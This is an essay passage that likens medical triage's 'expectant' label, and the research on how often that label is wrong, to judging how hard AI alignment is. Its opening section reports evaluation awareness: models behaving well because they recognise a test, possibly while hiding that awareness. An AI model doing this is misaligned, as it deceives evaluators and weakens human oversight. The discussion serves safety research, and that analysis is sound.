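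1 − 3.1 / 39 = 0.92

Under these assumptions, some of the improvement is real unless suspicion was that common. But the calculation can't show how much, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has appeared in more than one company's models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it is being tested. In contrast, a casualty who squeezes a responder's hand is not usually thinking about what the responder wants to see, and a malaria parasite looks the same whether or not anyone is examining it.

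Developers can respond by using evidence that depends less on staged tests. Anthropic says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability. Developers can also try to limit models' awareness of being tested. Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that increased this awareness in their work with larger models. But such selection may leave the awareness in place and only teach a model to stop mentioning it.

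### What a diagnosis would be worth

The value of information is how much better one can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. The invented figures from the worked example are enough to calculate it. The best choice without knowing the group was research aimed at middle worlds, which raised the probability of a good outcome by 0.060.

Now suppose a perfect test reveals the group before anyone spends the effort, and the only use of the answer is to redirect research to that group. The expected yield becomes

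0.3 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.069

Knowing for certain which group the actual world belongs to adds only 0.009, because planners in the middle group do what they would have done anyway, and planners in the other two groups switch to research that gains very little.

The sum looks different if a "hard" answer leads to a slowdown instead, with its gain of 0.15 in hard worlds:

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.111

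The same test is now worth 0.051, almost six times as much. Similarly, a blood test is worth little to a patient who will get the same tablets whatever the result. Diagnosis is useful mainly when it leads to a different treatment, and that treatment has to be available. If there were only an even chance that governments and companies would act on the answer, the yield would drop to 0.0885.

A less complete test could still be useful, depending on which groups it separates.

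| What planners learn | What they do | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Research for middle worlds | 0.060 |
| Only whether the world is easy | Research for easy worlds if it is, slowing if it isn't | 0.071 |
| Only whether the world is hard | Slowing if it is, research for middle worlds if it isn't | 0.105 |
| The exact group | Research for easy or middle worlds, slowing in hard ones | 0.111 |

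Learning whether the world is hard provides most of the value of a perfect test, while learning whether it is easy provides about a fifth. Unfortunately, the incidents of 2026 mainly help show whether the world is easy, and no recent evidence distinguishes middle worlds from hard ones nearly as well.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose a test raises an alarm in 80% of hard worlds and, wrongly, in 10% of the others. Planners who slow down after an alarm and otherwise do research for middle worlds can expect a yield of about 0.091. But models in hard worlds, where an accurate result is most useful, may behave well because they recognise the test. If this evaluation awareness reduces the alarm rate in those worlds to 20%, the yield falls to 0.064, hardly better than not testing.

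These yields also limit how much effort planners should spend on testing. If testing uses up part of the total effort and every gain shrinks in proportion, a perfect test that only redirects research would be worth up to 13% of the total, since 0.87 × 0.069 is about 0.060. If the test could also lead to a slowdown, it would be worth up to 46%. Much of today's safety testing presumably takes a smaller share than that, but it is also far from perfect.

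### Is measuring the difficulty easier than solving the problem?

There is a reasonable argument that even if alignment is very hard, finding out how hard it is may not be. Misalignment is easier to show than alignment, because one clear example is enough, whereas even a thousand clean tests can't show that a model is aligned. Researchers may also be able to produce the failures they fear on purpose in small systems, well before anyone knows how to prevent them in large ones. If training deceptive behaviour out of a small model turned out to be nearly impossible, that would be worth knowing even if no one had a solution. Someone who accepts this argument could put a good deal of effort into measurement first.

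Some of the things that would make alignment hard would also make the difficulty hard to see. If the worst failures appear only in systems at or above human level, experiments on weaker ones may miss them. When researchers deliberately build a failure into a model, they show that it can happen, which is useful, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

"Hard" is also a much bigger claim than "misaligned". One bad example can show that a particular model is misaligned or that a particular method has failed. It can't show that every method would fail, which a planner would want to know before giving up on research altogether. So needing only one example is less of an advantage than it first appears.

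A more promising measurement would test whether findings carry over from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the known failures of past generations to forecast those of each new generation, using only what was known about earlier ones. If the forecasts kept coming true, planners would have some reason to trust results from present systems. Repeated forecasting errors would be a reason to discount those results, including the encouraging ones.

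Planners who are considering a slowdown need to know whether the alignment methods likely to be ready before superintelligence arrives would fail. They may not need to know whether alignment is impossible. Answering the narrower question still requires predicting which methods will be ready in time and whether they would work on systems nobody has built, but researchers can at least study it one method at a time.

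## How often is the "expectant" label wrong?

A planner who calls a world hard makes much the same judgement as a medic who ties a black tag on a patient, namely that effort spent there would be wasted. Researchers can check some of the medical judgements, because hospitals have often treated patients whom a triage rule would have turned away. In four retrospective studies of such patients, between a quarter and a half survived.

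Those figures need careful reading because most research on triage accuracy measures mistakes other than wrongly labeling patients "expectant", and a patient's survival doesn't always mean the label was wrong.

### Overtriage, undertriage and a third mistake

In undertriage, as Christian defines it, staff fail to see how ill or badly injured a patient is, so treatment comes late. In overtriage, they overestimate how ill or injured a patient is and treat him ahead of people who need it more. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, measures overtriage as the share of casualties sent for immediate care who were not critically injured. If medics send forty people for immediate care and only ten are critically injured, the overtriage rate is 75%. Trauma centres normally accept a rate of about 50% so that they miss nobody.

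A medic who calls a savable patient expectant overestimates the injury, as in overtriage, but gives the patient too little care, as in undertriage. Because the mistake fits neither category, it is easy to miss in the statistics. Frykberg reports that almost all published accounts of terrorist bombings are free of undertriage, but he defines undertriage as putting a critically injured casualty in the delayed group, so a casualty wrongly set aside as expectant would not count.

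Rescuers worry about leaving a salvageable person to die. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) describes a proposal to spare inexperienced rescuers this fear by adding a blue tag to START for casualties who might otherwise be labelled expectant. The tag would rank between immediate and delayed.

The "expectant" label can also mean either that no available treatment would save the patient, or that saving her would take so much time and equipment that several others would die. Frykberg includes the second meaning and accepts that medics in a disaster must leave some casualties untreated "even though possibly salvageable". If such a patient later recovers in a well-equipped hospital, her recovery disproves the first claim but not the second. The studies below mostly test the first claim.

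### A train crash and ten bombings

On 23 April 2002 a freight train collided head-on with a commuter train carrying 262 people in Orange County, California. Paramedics sorted the casualties with START. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, found hospital records for 148 of the casualties and compared each tag with what the patient turned out to need. A red tag was correct if the patient met any of a fixed list of criteria for an immediate threat to life within six hours of reaching hospital. A yellow tag was correct if the patient met none of them but stayed in hospital for at least a day. A green tag was correct for everyone else.

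| Tag | Casualties who received it | Casualties who should have received it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 22 | 2 |
| Yellow | 68 | 26 |
| Green | 58 | 120 |

The paramedics had rated 79 people too urgent and three not urgent enough, and placed 66 correctly, or 45%. Some of the mistakes were the paramedics' rather than the chart's, since the records describe seven people with red or yellow tags as walking at the scene, which should have put them in green. The tags were still useful for prioritizing patients. Given two casualties with different outcomes, there was an 81% chance that the worse-off one had the more urgent tag, and patients with red tags typically reached hospital about an hour before the rest.

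Kahn and colleagues could not assess the black tag because paramedics had used it only once. Their standard for red was also based on how severe the injury was, not on whether treatment would work. Both patients who met that standard died, one on arrival and the other about six weeks later. So the best-known check of START against a real disaster provides a lot of evidence about overtriage but none about how often rescuers give up on someone they could have saved.

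The research on bombings has a similar gap. Frykberg and Tepas (1988) reviewed 220 incidents with 3,357 casualties in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*. On average, 59% of the survivors sent to hospital or evacuated were not critically injured. In the major incidents, a larger share of critically injured patients died when this rate was higher.

Frykberg found the same pattern in his later review of ten bombings or groups of bombings. After the Guildford pub bombings of 1974, the overtriage rate was 8% and all 22 critically injured patients lived. After the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, the rate was 80% and seven of the 19 critically injured patients died. Across the ten, the correlation between the overtriage rate and the death rate among the critically injured was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. He attributes this to crowds of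 lightly injured people making it harder to find the few who will die without immediate help.

If Frykberg is right, sending help where it isn't needed can kill people, which supports being strict about who gets treated. But he has only ten data points, and some rest on very few patients. Three people were critically injured at Cu Chi in Vietnam and four at the Old Bailey in London, and one died in each place. One more death would have raised the death rate by 33 percentage points at Cu Chi or 25 at the Old Bailey. Distance may also explain part of the pattern. Frykberg notes that in isolated places such as Beirut, medics had to evacuate everybody, which raised overtriage, and the journey delayed treatment for the critically injured. He also cites a computer simulation of a hospital's disaster plan in which halving overtriage from 50% to 25% made no difference to the outcome.

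Responders look much more accurate in exercises. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application* reports that responders using START correctly triaged 83.6% of 1,090 simulated casualties. This is higher than the 45% after the train crash partly because "correct" means something different in each case. In an exercise, a responder who applies the chart properly presumably gets the organisers' answer. After the crash, the tag had to match what later happened to a real person, so a responder could follow the chart perfectly and still be wrong.

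A few accuracy figures exist for the black tag. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a review of 13 studies, includes a 2015 study by Mary Colleen Bhalla and colleagues, who applied START to 100 injured patients. Every black tag was correct, but only half of the patients who belonged in that category received one. Those percentages are consistent with a total of three black tags, which would be too few to show whether the error rate is low or fairly high.

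Larger studies test how well triage tags predict death, which is easier. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review and guideline update, describes one that applied START to 530,695 trauma patients. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse rating than a randomly chosen one who lived. START scored about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but the patients were not in a mass-casualty incident, and ranking people by risk of death doesn't show at what level of risk treatment stops being worthwhile.

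### Patients whom hospitals would have refused

Intensive care provides better evidence because pandemic triage rules specify which patients to refuse a bed, and researchers can apply those rules to old patient records.

An expert panel in Ontario drafted the first of these rules in 2006, in case an influenza pandemic filled every intensive-care unit. It relies heavily on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score from 0 to 24 that rises as more of a patient's organs fail. A patient is labelled "blue", meaning expectant, if the score is above 11 or does not improve enough within a set time. Patients are also labelled blue, whatever their score, if they are over 85 or have certain conditions, including metastatic cancer and some cardiac arrests.

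Christian, Hamielec and colleagues (2009), in *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool*, tried the rule on 234 patients whom two Canadian intensive-care units had treated during eight busy weeks without a pandemic. For the patients who needed triage, intensive-care doctors read the files one day at a time, without knowing the outcomes, and decided as though beds had run out. Two doctors reviewed each file, and a third settled disagreements.

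On admission, 65 patients would have been blue, and 16 of them (25%) survived, compared with 94% of red patients, the highest priority, and 62.5% of yellow patients. Including those whose label would have changed over the following days, 93 patients would have been blue at some point. Of these, 30 survived, and 13 of the survivors went home rather than to another hospital or a care facility.

The overall survival rate was 32%, but it varied widely with the reason for the blue label, although the groups are small. One of the 13 patients labeled because of a cardiac arrest survived, as did five of the 11 with metastatic cancer and four of the 20 with a SOFA score above 11. Another 17 were labeled only because a lower score had not improved in time, and 13 of them survived, so giving up on patients for recovering too slowly would have been wrong about three times in four.

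The four doctors also often disagreed, even though three of them had helped write the rule. They felt confident in 68% of their decisions, against a target of 90%, and a third doctor had to settle 55% of cases, against a target of 5%. Much of the disagreement was between two of the doctors.

In a short conference report, *Pandemic triage*, Guest, Tantam and Tantam (2009) applied the same rule to 190 emergency admissions at a 28-bed unit. The rule would have excluded 61 patients within 48 hours, and 29 of them (48%) left hospital alive. On admission, it identified only 27% of the patients who later died. Guest et al. called the criteria "not fit for purpose" because a hospital using them would have refused many people who could recover and still had too few beds.

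Both studies used patients from ordinary times, but COVID-19 made it possible to test such rules on patients from a pandemic. *Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* randomly sampled 205 of the 1,002 patients put on ventilators at three New York City hospitals in spring 2020. Under guidelines adapted from New York State's, 117 of the 205 would have been refused a ventilator or lost the one they had. Of those 117, 28 (24%) survived. The survival rate among the other 88 was 42%, so the rule separated patients with better prospects from those with worse ones, but not by much.

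In *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* (2023), Donat, Mellati and colleagues tested a national triage rule on 225 COVID-19 patients at three French hospitals, which had found enough beds to avoid using it. The rule would have given 30 of the patients the lowest priority on admission. By the end of the study, 16 of those 30 had died, 13 had left intensive care alive and one was still in intensive care.

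| Study | Patients labelled beyond help, or last in line | Survivors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | 93, at any point | 30 (32%) |
| Guest and colleagues | 61, within 48 hours | 29 (48%) |
| *Modeling Outcomes* | 117, at any point | 28 (24%) |
| Donat and colleagues | 30, on admission | 13 (43%), with one still in intensive care |

Adding the rows gives 100 survivors out of 301, or about one in three. The studies differ too much in their rules, diseases and follow-up periods for this to be an estimate of any particular survival rate, but all four directly test the expectant label or its nearest equivalent.

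These figures could overstate or understate the error rate. The patients had full intensive care, and in a real shortage they would have had less of everything, so fewer might have survived. But doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 14 of the 30 French patients, some of whom might otherwise have lived. Some of the 100 survivors would probably have recovered on an ordinary ward, so for them the label was wrong but harmless.

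Around the tenth day, 15 of the 30 low-priority French patients were still in intensive care. When Donat and colleagues sorted these 15 again, three stayed at the lowest priority and six moved to the highest. Of 109 patients who had started with the highest priority and were still in intensive care, 34 dropped to the lowest. Priority matched survival more closely after this second sorting, which is evidence for re-triage.

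### A weak score in wide use

According to CHEST's *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care*, 58% of US state protocols and 62% of published triage protocols use SOFA as a core component, and more than half exclude patients who score above 11. SOFA was a tool for judging the risk of death from sepsis, the body's extreme response to infection, and nobody could be sure in advance that it would work for COVID-19.

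Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, found that the score barely predicted which of the sickest patients would die. NEJM Journal Watch describes the sample as 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator, in 18 American intensive-care units. The researchers scored each patient on the worst readings from the two days before the breathing tube went in. Nearly three-quarters died or went to a hospice. CHEST gives the AUC as 0.59, which means that, given one patient who would die and one who would live, a doctor relying on the score would correctly identify which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

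Raschke and colleagues tested how well the score predicts death. They didn't count how many patients a particular cut-off would have excluded, or how many of those patients lived. But their result helps explain the table above, because a rule can't identify which patients are beyond saving if it relies on a score that barely distinguishes those who die from those who live.

The errors are also systematic. Miller (2021) found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with white ones, so a hospital relying on it would wrongly give up on Black patients more often. Looking at more patients does not correct this error, because it recurs in each new case.

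### Wrong about many patients, better overall

Christian disputes part of the case for scrapping these rules. He says that critics of SOFA have judged it by what happens to individual patients, when the purpose of triage is to raise the number of survivors in the whole population. A rule can be wrong about a third of the people it excludes and still raise that number, provided the beds go to patients who benefit more.

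In the Ontario study, the rule would have cut the total time patients spent in intensive care from 1,701 days to 806. Within those 806 days, the hospitals would have cared for the 81 survivors who needed intensive care and were never blue, or about ten days per survivor. At that rate, the 895 days saved would have been enough, as a rough estimate, for about 90 more survivors. But at most 30 blue patients who in fact lived would have died under the rule.

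This calculation, which is not in the study, assumes a long queue of similar patients who would all have died without a bed. The rule saves lives only when beds are short. There was no such queue in the eight weeks the study covered, so applying the rule then would have caused deaths without saving anyone else.

Donat and colleagues did a similar calculation more carefully. They assumed that all the lowest-priority patients would die without intensive care, worked out how many bed-days this would free, assigned those days to higher-priority patients, and counted the survivors. Sorting patients on admission and again about ten days later would have saved 28 to 40 more lives than no triage. The researchers acknowledge that some patients might still die avoidably under this protocol.

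The simulation counts as evidence for triage under uncertainty, but the data behind it have a limitation. None of the four studies observed what would have happened to the same patients without intensive care, so none measured the gain from it. Suppose all the Ontario patients who were blue on admission would have died on an ordinary ward. Intensive care then raised their chance of survival by 25 percentage points. If the red patients, 94% of whom survived, would have had a 75% chance on the ward, intensive care raised theirs by only 19 points. Under the rule, beds would then have gone to the wrong group, even though the rule predicted survival well. The 75% is invented, and many red patients were probably in much more danger than that. But a high survival rate can mean either that treatment works or that patients hardly needed it, and the records don't show which.

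Moskop and Iserson put a similar condition on the original battlefield rule. They argue that setting aside the mortally wounded makes the best use of surgeons if triage officers can judge accurately which wounds are mortal. Without that ability, the argument is much weaker, even if everyone accepts the principle behind it.

### Two countries that "couldn't be saved"

Some writers have applied the three-way rule outside medicine. The best-known attempt is *Famine 1975!* (1967), in which the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, predicted that mass famine would reach the poorer countries within a decade. They expected that America would not have enough spare grain for everyone, so they proposed that it sort countries the way an army doctor sorts the wounded: those that could manage without help, those that would survive if they received food, and those that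 could not be saved whatever America sent. They put India and Egypt in the last group.

Neither country collapsed. American grain continued to reach India through the droughts of the mid-1960s, and Indian farmers adopted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. India's grain harvest more than doubled over the next 25 years. The country had about half a billion people when the book appeared and has more than 1.4 billion today. It has had widespread hunger and malnutrition since then, but not the general famine the Paddocks expected. Egypt's population has roughly tripled. The country still can't grow enough food for its people, and avoids famine by importing huge amounts of wheat.

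The label was wrong in both cases, for somewhat different reasons. In India, farming improved through new methods that the Paddocks had considered but expected to come too late. Egypt could draw on resources that they had left out of their estimate, including decades of trade and subsidised imports. The Paddocks had treated their estimate of the available help as fixed.

Two countries are too few to estimate an error rate, and we can't know how the rest of the Paddocks' scheme would have performed, because no government adopted it. If America had taken their advice and cut off food aid to India in 1967, many people might have died, and the label would have seemed much more accurate than it was. The case still shows that confident, well-informed people can misjudge a whole country. The Paddocks had statistics on harvests, population and rainfall, and they were predicting only eight years ahead.

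### No record for worlds

In all these checks, somebody had treated the patient, or fed the country, despite the label. That is how researchers learned that a third of the patients in the four studies had lived.

There is no such record for AI, and there will be at most one outcome to learn from. If AI goes well, people will know that the world was not hard and that the "expectant" label was wrong. If it goes badly, they won't be able to confirm the label, because they can't tell a hard world from a middle one in which researchers chose the wrong project or started too late. Even a clear answer would be a single case, which can't show how often the label is wrong.

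Nobody has ever recorded a mistake in calling a world hard, but nobody has been able to check. The error rate is unknown, and the lack of recorded mistakes doesn't show that it is low.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the sum. In the earlier worked example, hard worlds had a probability of 0.3, and a unit of effort there gained 0.01 if the label was right and 0.20 if it was wrong. Writing q for the probability that it is wrong, the value of working on hard worlds is

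0.3 × (0.01 + 0.19q)

At q = 1/3, roughly the proportion in the four hospital studies, research aimed at hard worlds is worth 0.022, still well below the 0.060 for research aimed at middle worlds. But when earlier work had already used up most of the opportunities in middle worlds, their value fell to 0.012, and hard worlds come first whenever q is above about 0.16. No one has measured q, so in that case the choice depends on how often a planner thinks people wrongly call a world hard. The planner should stay with middle worlds if the estimate is one time in twenty, but switch to hard worlds if it is one time in three.

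The hospital figure of a third can't stand in for the true q for AI, which could be higher or lower. The doctors had seen thousands of similar patients, so their judgements should be better than a guess about systems that don't exist. But recovery from organ failure depends on many accidents in the body and on the ward, while whether a particular training method works on a superintelligence may have a definite answer that a good argument could reach.

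The habit of asking why a case got its label might carry over to AI. In the Ontario study, a cardiac arrest was a much better reason for giving up than a lack of improvement over a few days. Someone might likewise call alignment hopeless because of an argument that no method could work, or because years of research have produced little. MIRI relies mainly on arguments of the first kind, but its researchers also mention that two decades of work left the field nowhere near a solution. The comparison can't show that slow progress is also weak evidence that alignment is hopeless, but it is a reason to state the two grounds separately, so that others can reject one without rejecting both.

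The closest thing to a track record comes from forecasts on a different question, how fast AI will become more capable. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Events have begun to test these forecasts, as survivors tested the triage rules, and the errors tend to be in the same direction. Averaging more experts' views would not remove an error that most of them share.

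It is hard to say whether this should raise or lower estimates of how many worlds are hard. If capabilities arrive sooner than experts expect, researchers will have less time, and some worlds that looked middling will turn out to be beyond reach. But more capable systems might also do some of the safety research themselves, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments did on a small scale, which would bring some hard worlds back within reach.

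## What should be done for cases labelled beyond help?

A black tag means that nobody can save the casualty with the resources at hand, so the tag no longer applies when those resources grow. Lee notes that by the Korean and Vietnam wars, armies could move wounded soldiers quickly to well-equipped hospitals, so medics shifted from treating them at the scene to evacuating them. An aid station in 1916 could do little for a soldier with a deep belly wound, but fifty years later a helicopter might have got a soldier with the same wound to a surgeon in time.

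After a medic tags a patient black, the main remaining task is re-triage. A specific person has to be responsible for it, because everyone else is busy with patients tagged red. That person reassesses the patients in the expectant area at regular intervals, and again whenever an ambulance returns or a surgeon becomes free.

Meanwhile, the casualty gets comfort care, such as pain relief, water and company. This care uses few scarce resources. It is meant to reduce suffering and should not hasten death.

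When doctors can't tell whether treatment would help, they can also run a time-limited trial. They agree with the patient or family to treat fully for a fixed period, name the signs of improvement they hope to see, and decide again at the end. Choosing the period is difficult. The Ontario triage rule included something like a trial. It would have excluded some patients only because they improved too slowly, and most of those patients survived.

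### How a prognosis can cause the death it predicts

Doctors learn which patients are beyond help partly from the records of earlier patients. If doctors withdrew life support from some of those patients, the records mix deaths nobody could have prevented with deaths that resulted from withdrawing it.

An invented example shows how this can build on itself. A hundred patients share a worrying sign on a brain scan. Doctors withdraw life support from 80, who all die, and keep treating the other 20, of whom eight live. Recorded survival is 8%. Other doctors read that figure and withdraw support from 95 of the next hundred patients. Two of the remaining five live, and recorded survival drops to 2%. Treatment worked equally well both times, saving 40% of those who received it.

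This could happen often. According to *Burying our mistakes*, an article on the ethics of uncertain prognosis, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

Becker and colleagues (2001), in *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied 87 consecutive patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, and doctors had withdrawn support from 23 of them. The researchers built a statistical model to predict outcomes from the patients' condition and the features of the bleed. Once they added withdrawal of support to the model, the other variables no longer had any predictive value. They concluded that the level of medical support was the most important factor in a patient's outcome.

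The model alone can't support a conclusion that strong. Withdrawing life support from someone with a severe brain injury almost always leads to death, so a model that includes withdrawal will predict death well even if doctors withdrew support only from patients who would have died anyway. The study's other findings are better evidence for the conclusion. A survey of the hospital's neurologists and neurosurgeons suggested that they tended to be too pessimistic about newly admitted patients, and some patients in categories traditionally considered hopeless did reasonably well after aggressive treatment.

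A later study came closer to a time-limited trial. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, summarises work by Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) on 109 patients with brain haemorrhage who had full support for at least five days. About 20% died within 30 days, roughly 30 percentage points below the rate predicted by a standard severity score. But families or doctors had ruled out resuscitation within five days for 148 of the 417 patients the researchers considered, so the patients who remained may have had better prospects than their scores suggested.

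### Estimating who might have recovered

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient if treatment had continued. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, tried to estimate it from similar patients in TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) reports a sample of 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres.

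The researchers first modelled how likely doctors were to withdraw life support from each patient, given the patient's injuries, age and social circumstances. They then matched patients who had died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar probability of withdrawal but whose treatment had continued. If both patients had a 20% probability, for instance, the treated patient's outcome served as an estimate of how the other might have fared with continued treatment.

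Of 90 patients who died after withdrawal, 80 had a match. The researchers had six-month results for 56 treated patients, of whom 31 (55%) had died. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence, roughly the ability to spend eight hours a day without help. Mass General Brigham puts that share at more than 40%. As shares of all 56 patients, these figures are at least 13% and 18%, so even with continued treatment, most patients like these would probably have died or stayed heavily dependent.

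Patients had better prospects when withdrawal had been less likely. Among those with an estimated probability of withdrawal below 27%, at least half the survivors were partly independent by six months. Among those between 27% and 70%, no survivors were partly independent by six months, but two had reached a fairly high level of independence by one year.

The matching accounts only for what the researchers recorded. If doctors noticed warning signs that never entered the data, the patients who died after withdrawal were sicker than their matches, and the estimates are too hopeful. The groups were also small. None of the patients who died had been pronounced brain dead, so the results don't apply to brain death.

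Later work suggests that doctors often decide before signs of recovery appear. *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), from the Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC, reports on more than 500 patients, some of whom researchers followed for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had become at least partly independent by 24 months. The lead author, Shawn Eagle, says patients who recover well often don't start following commands until close to two weeks after the injury, while withdrawal of life support often comes within three days. A three-day trial would have missed those recoveries. Eagle also says withdrawal is sometimes the right decision.

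Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to judge individual cases instead of matching patients. They collected the records of 1,431 people who had died in hospital after a cardiac arrest because doctors withdrew life support, their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each case and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

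| Chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert thought the chance was this high | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

Whether these patients were "beyond help" depends heavily on how small a chance still counts and on which expert a family happened to get. Specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. The estimates are opinions, and hindsight may have lowered them, since the experts knew that the patients had died.

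### Memorial Medical Center

Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on 29 August 2005, and the flooding that followed cut off Memorial Medical Center, a hospital with more than 200 patients. The journalist Sheri Fink (2009) spent two and a half years reconstructing what happened there.

As the water rose on 30 August, many of the hospital's roughly two dozen doctors met to plan an evacuation. They agreed to send babies, pregnant women and critically ill adults first. Richard Deichmann, who was organising the doctors, suggested that patients with Do Not Resuscitate orders should go last because they had the "least to lose". Such an order means only that staff should not revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped, and people who sign one may have years to live. The decision didn't seem momentous because the doctors expected rescuers to take everybody within hours.

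The backup generators failed early the next morning. Staff sorted the remaining hundred or so patients into three groups and taped a sheet of paper with the group number to each patient's chest. Those who could sit up or walk got a 1 and had first priority. Patients who needed more help got a 2. Patients whom doctors considered very ill, or who had a Do Not Resuscitate order, got a 3 and were to leave last. Anna Pou, a cancer surgeon, did much of the sorting with a team of nurses. They had little or no training in triage and followed no set procedure. Staff also limited drips and oxygen for waiting patients. Patients marked 3 therefore faced the longest wait in severe heat with little treatment, which could easily make a poor prognosis come true.

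Vera LeBlanc, 82, was recovering from surgery for colon cancer and had a Do Not Resuscitate order. Doctors told her son and daughter-in-law that they couldn't take her. The couple carried her out to an airboat anyway, and she smiled and chatted on the way.

On the morning of 1 September, many helicopters and boats arrived. By Fink's count, staff injected at least 17 patients that day with morphine, the sedative midazolam or both, while rescuers were emptying the hospital. Some were extremely ill and might not have survived the journey. Others were almost certainly not close to death, according to staff who had treated them and a doctor who reviewed their records for investigators.

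Emmett Everett, a 61-year-old paraplegic man marked 3, was alert that morning and had eaten breakfast, and he had no Do Not Resuscitate order. Staff on his floor concluded that at 380 pounds he was too heavy to move. People who ran the evacuation later told Fink that they would have found a way to move him, but nobody had told them he was there. He was dead by the afternoon. Another patient, Rodney Scott, weighed more than 300 pounds and couldn't walk, and a doctor had ranked him last. Four men pushed his wheelchair into a helicopter at about nine that evening.

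Witnesses disagree about the purpose of the injections. John Thiele, a doctor who gave some of them, told Fink that "the goal was death". A nursing executive told investigators that Pou had spoken of lethal doses. Pou denied this through her lawyer. She has said that she gave drugs to relieve pain and anxiety and that she does not believe in euthanasia.

In July 2006, state agents arrested Pou and two nurses and accused them of second-degree murder in four of the deaths. Several outside experts told the coroner that most or all of nine deaths on Everett's floor were homicides. Another expert thought nobody could establish the cause of death in bodies that had lain in the heat for ten days. Prosecutors dropped the case against the nurses in return for their testimony, a grand jury declined to indict Pou in 2007, and nobody stood trial. The state later agreed to pay Pou's legal fees.

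Staff had ranked the patients because few helicopters were coming, and many patients kept their numbers when more came. Fink remarks that people easily forget to reassess patients after ranking them. But the airport where many evacuees landed had too few staff to provide even basic nursing, and Thiele believed that the patients he injected would have died there.

Memorial's 246-page emergency plan contained no guidance for a complete power failure or for an evacuation through flooded streets. The ethicist John Moskop argues in *Triage during mass disaster* (2006) that people should settle the ethical questions when they design the criteria, so that a triage officer doesn't have to work them out during the emergency. People should also decide in advance when a label expires.

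### Time as a resource

Labels on AI futures also depend on resources. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates fixed technical facts from what people can change. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts, such as which kinds of training produce a system that schemes against its developers. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles a civilisation could cope with. In these terms, a hard world is one whose problem profile falls outside that range. People can bring it within the range by becoming more competent.

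Carlsmith lists three main ways to do this: better safety techniques, more accurate evaluation of risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or stop AI development when safety requires it. Restraint allows more time for the other two.

The earlier threshold model, in which solving alignment takes between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, gives a rough idea of how much extra time would help. Suppose that a thousand researchers are working on the problem, that little of the earlier work counts toward the total, and that a slowdown adds ten years.

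| Years left without a slowdown | Chance of success | Chance with ten more years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

With five years left, for instance, the researchers complete 5,000 researcher-years, and their chance of success is ln(50) / ln(1,000) = 0.57. Ten more years would bring the total to 15,000 and the chance to 0.73. The extra decade therefore turns failure into success in 16% of cases, and those worlds were hard only because time was short. The same decade raises the chance more when less time remains, because it multiplies the total work by a larger factor. It doesn't help in worlds where no solution exists, and it helps less than the table shows if researchers learn more slowly without newer models to study.

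A delay also needs a plan for what comes next. Carlsmith treats a global pause as a "waystation", a milestone that makes the final goal easier to reach. He understands MIRI's strategy as a pause followed by "enhanced human labor", which means work by people whose abilities biology or technology has improved, or even by working copies of human brains on computers. These workers might solve alignment where ordinary researchers could not. Similarly, a ventilator can keep a patient alive until a surgeon is ready, but it does much less good if no surgeon is coming.

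In 2026 the idea of slowing down reached the heads of the largest AI companies. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

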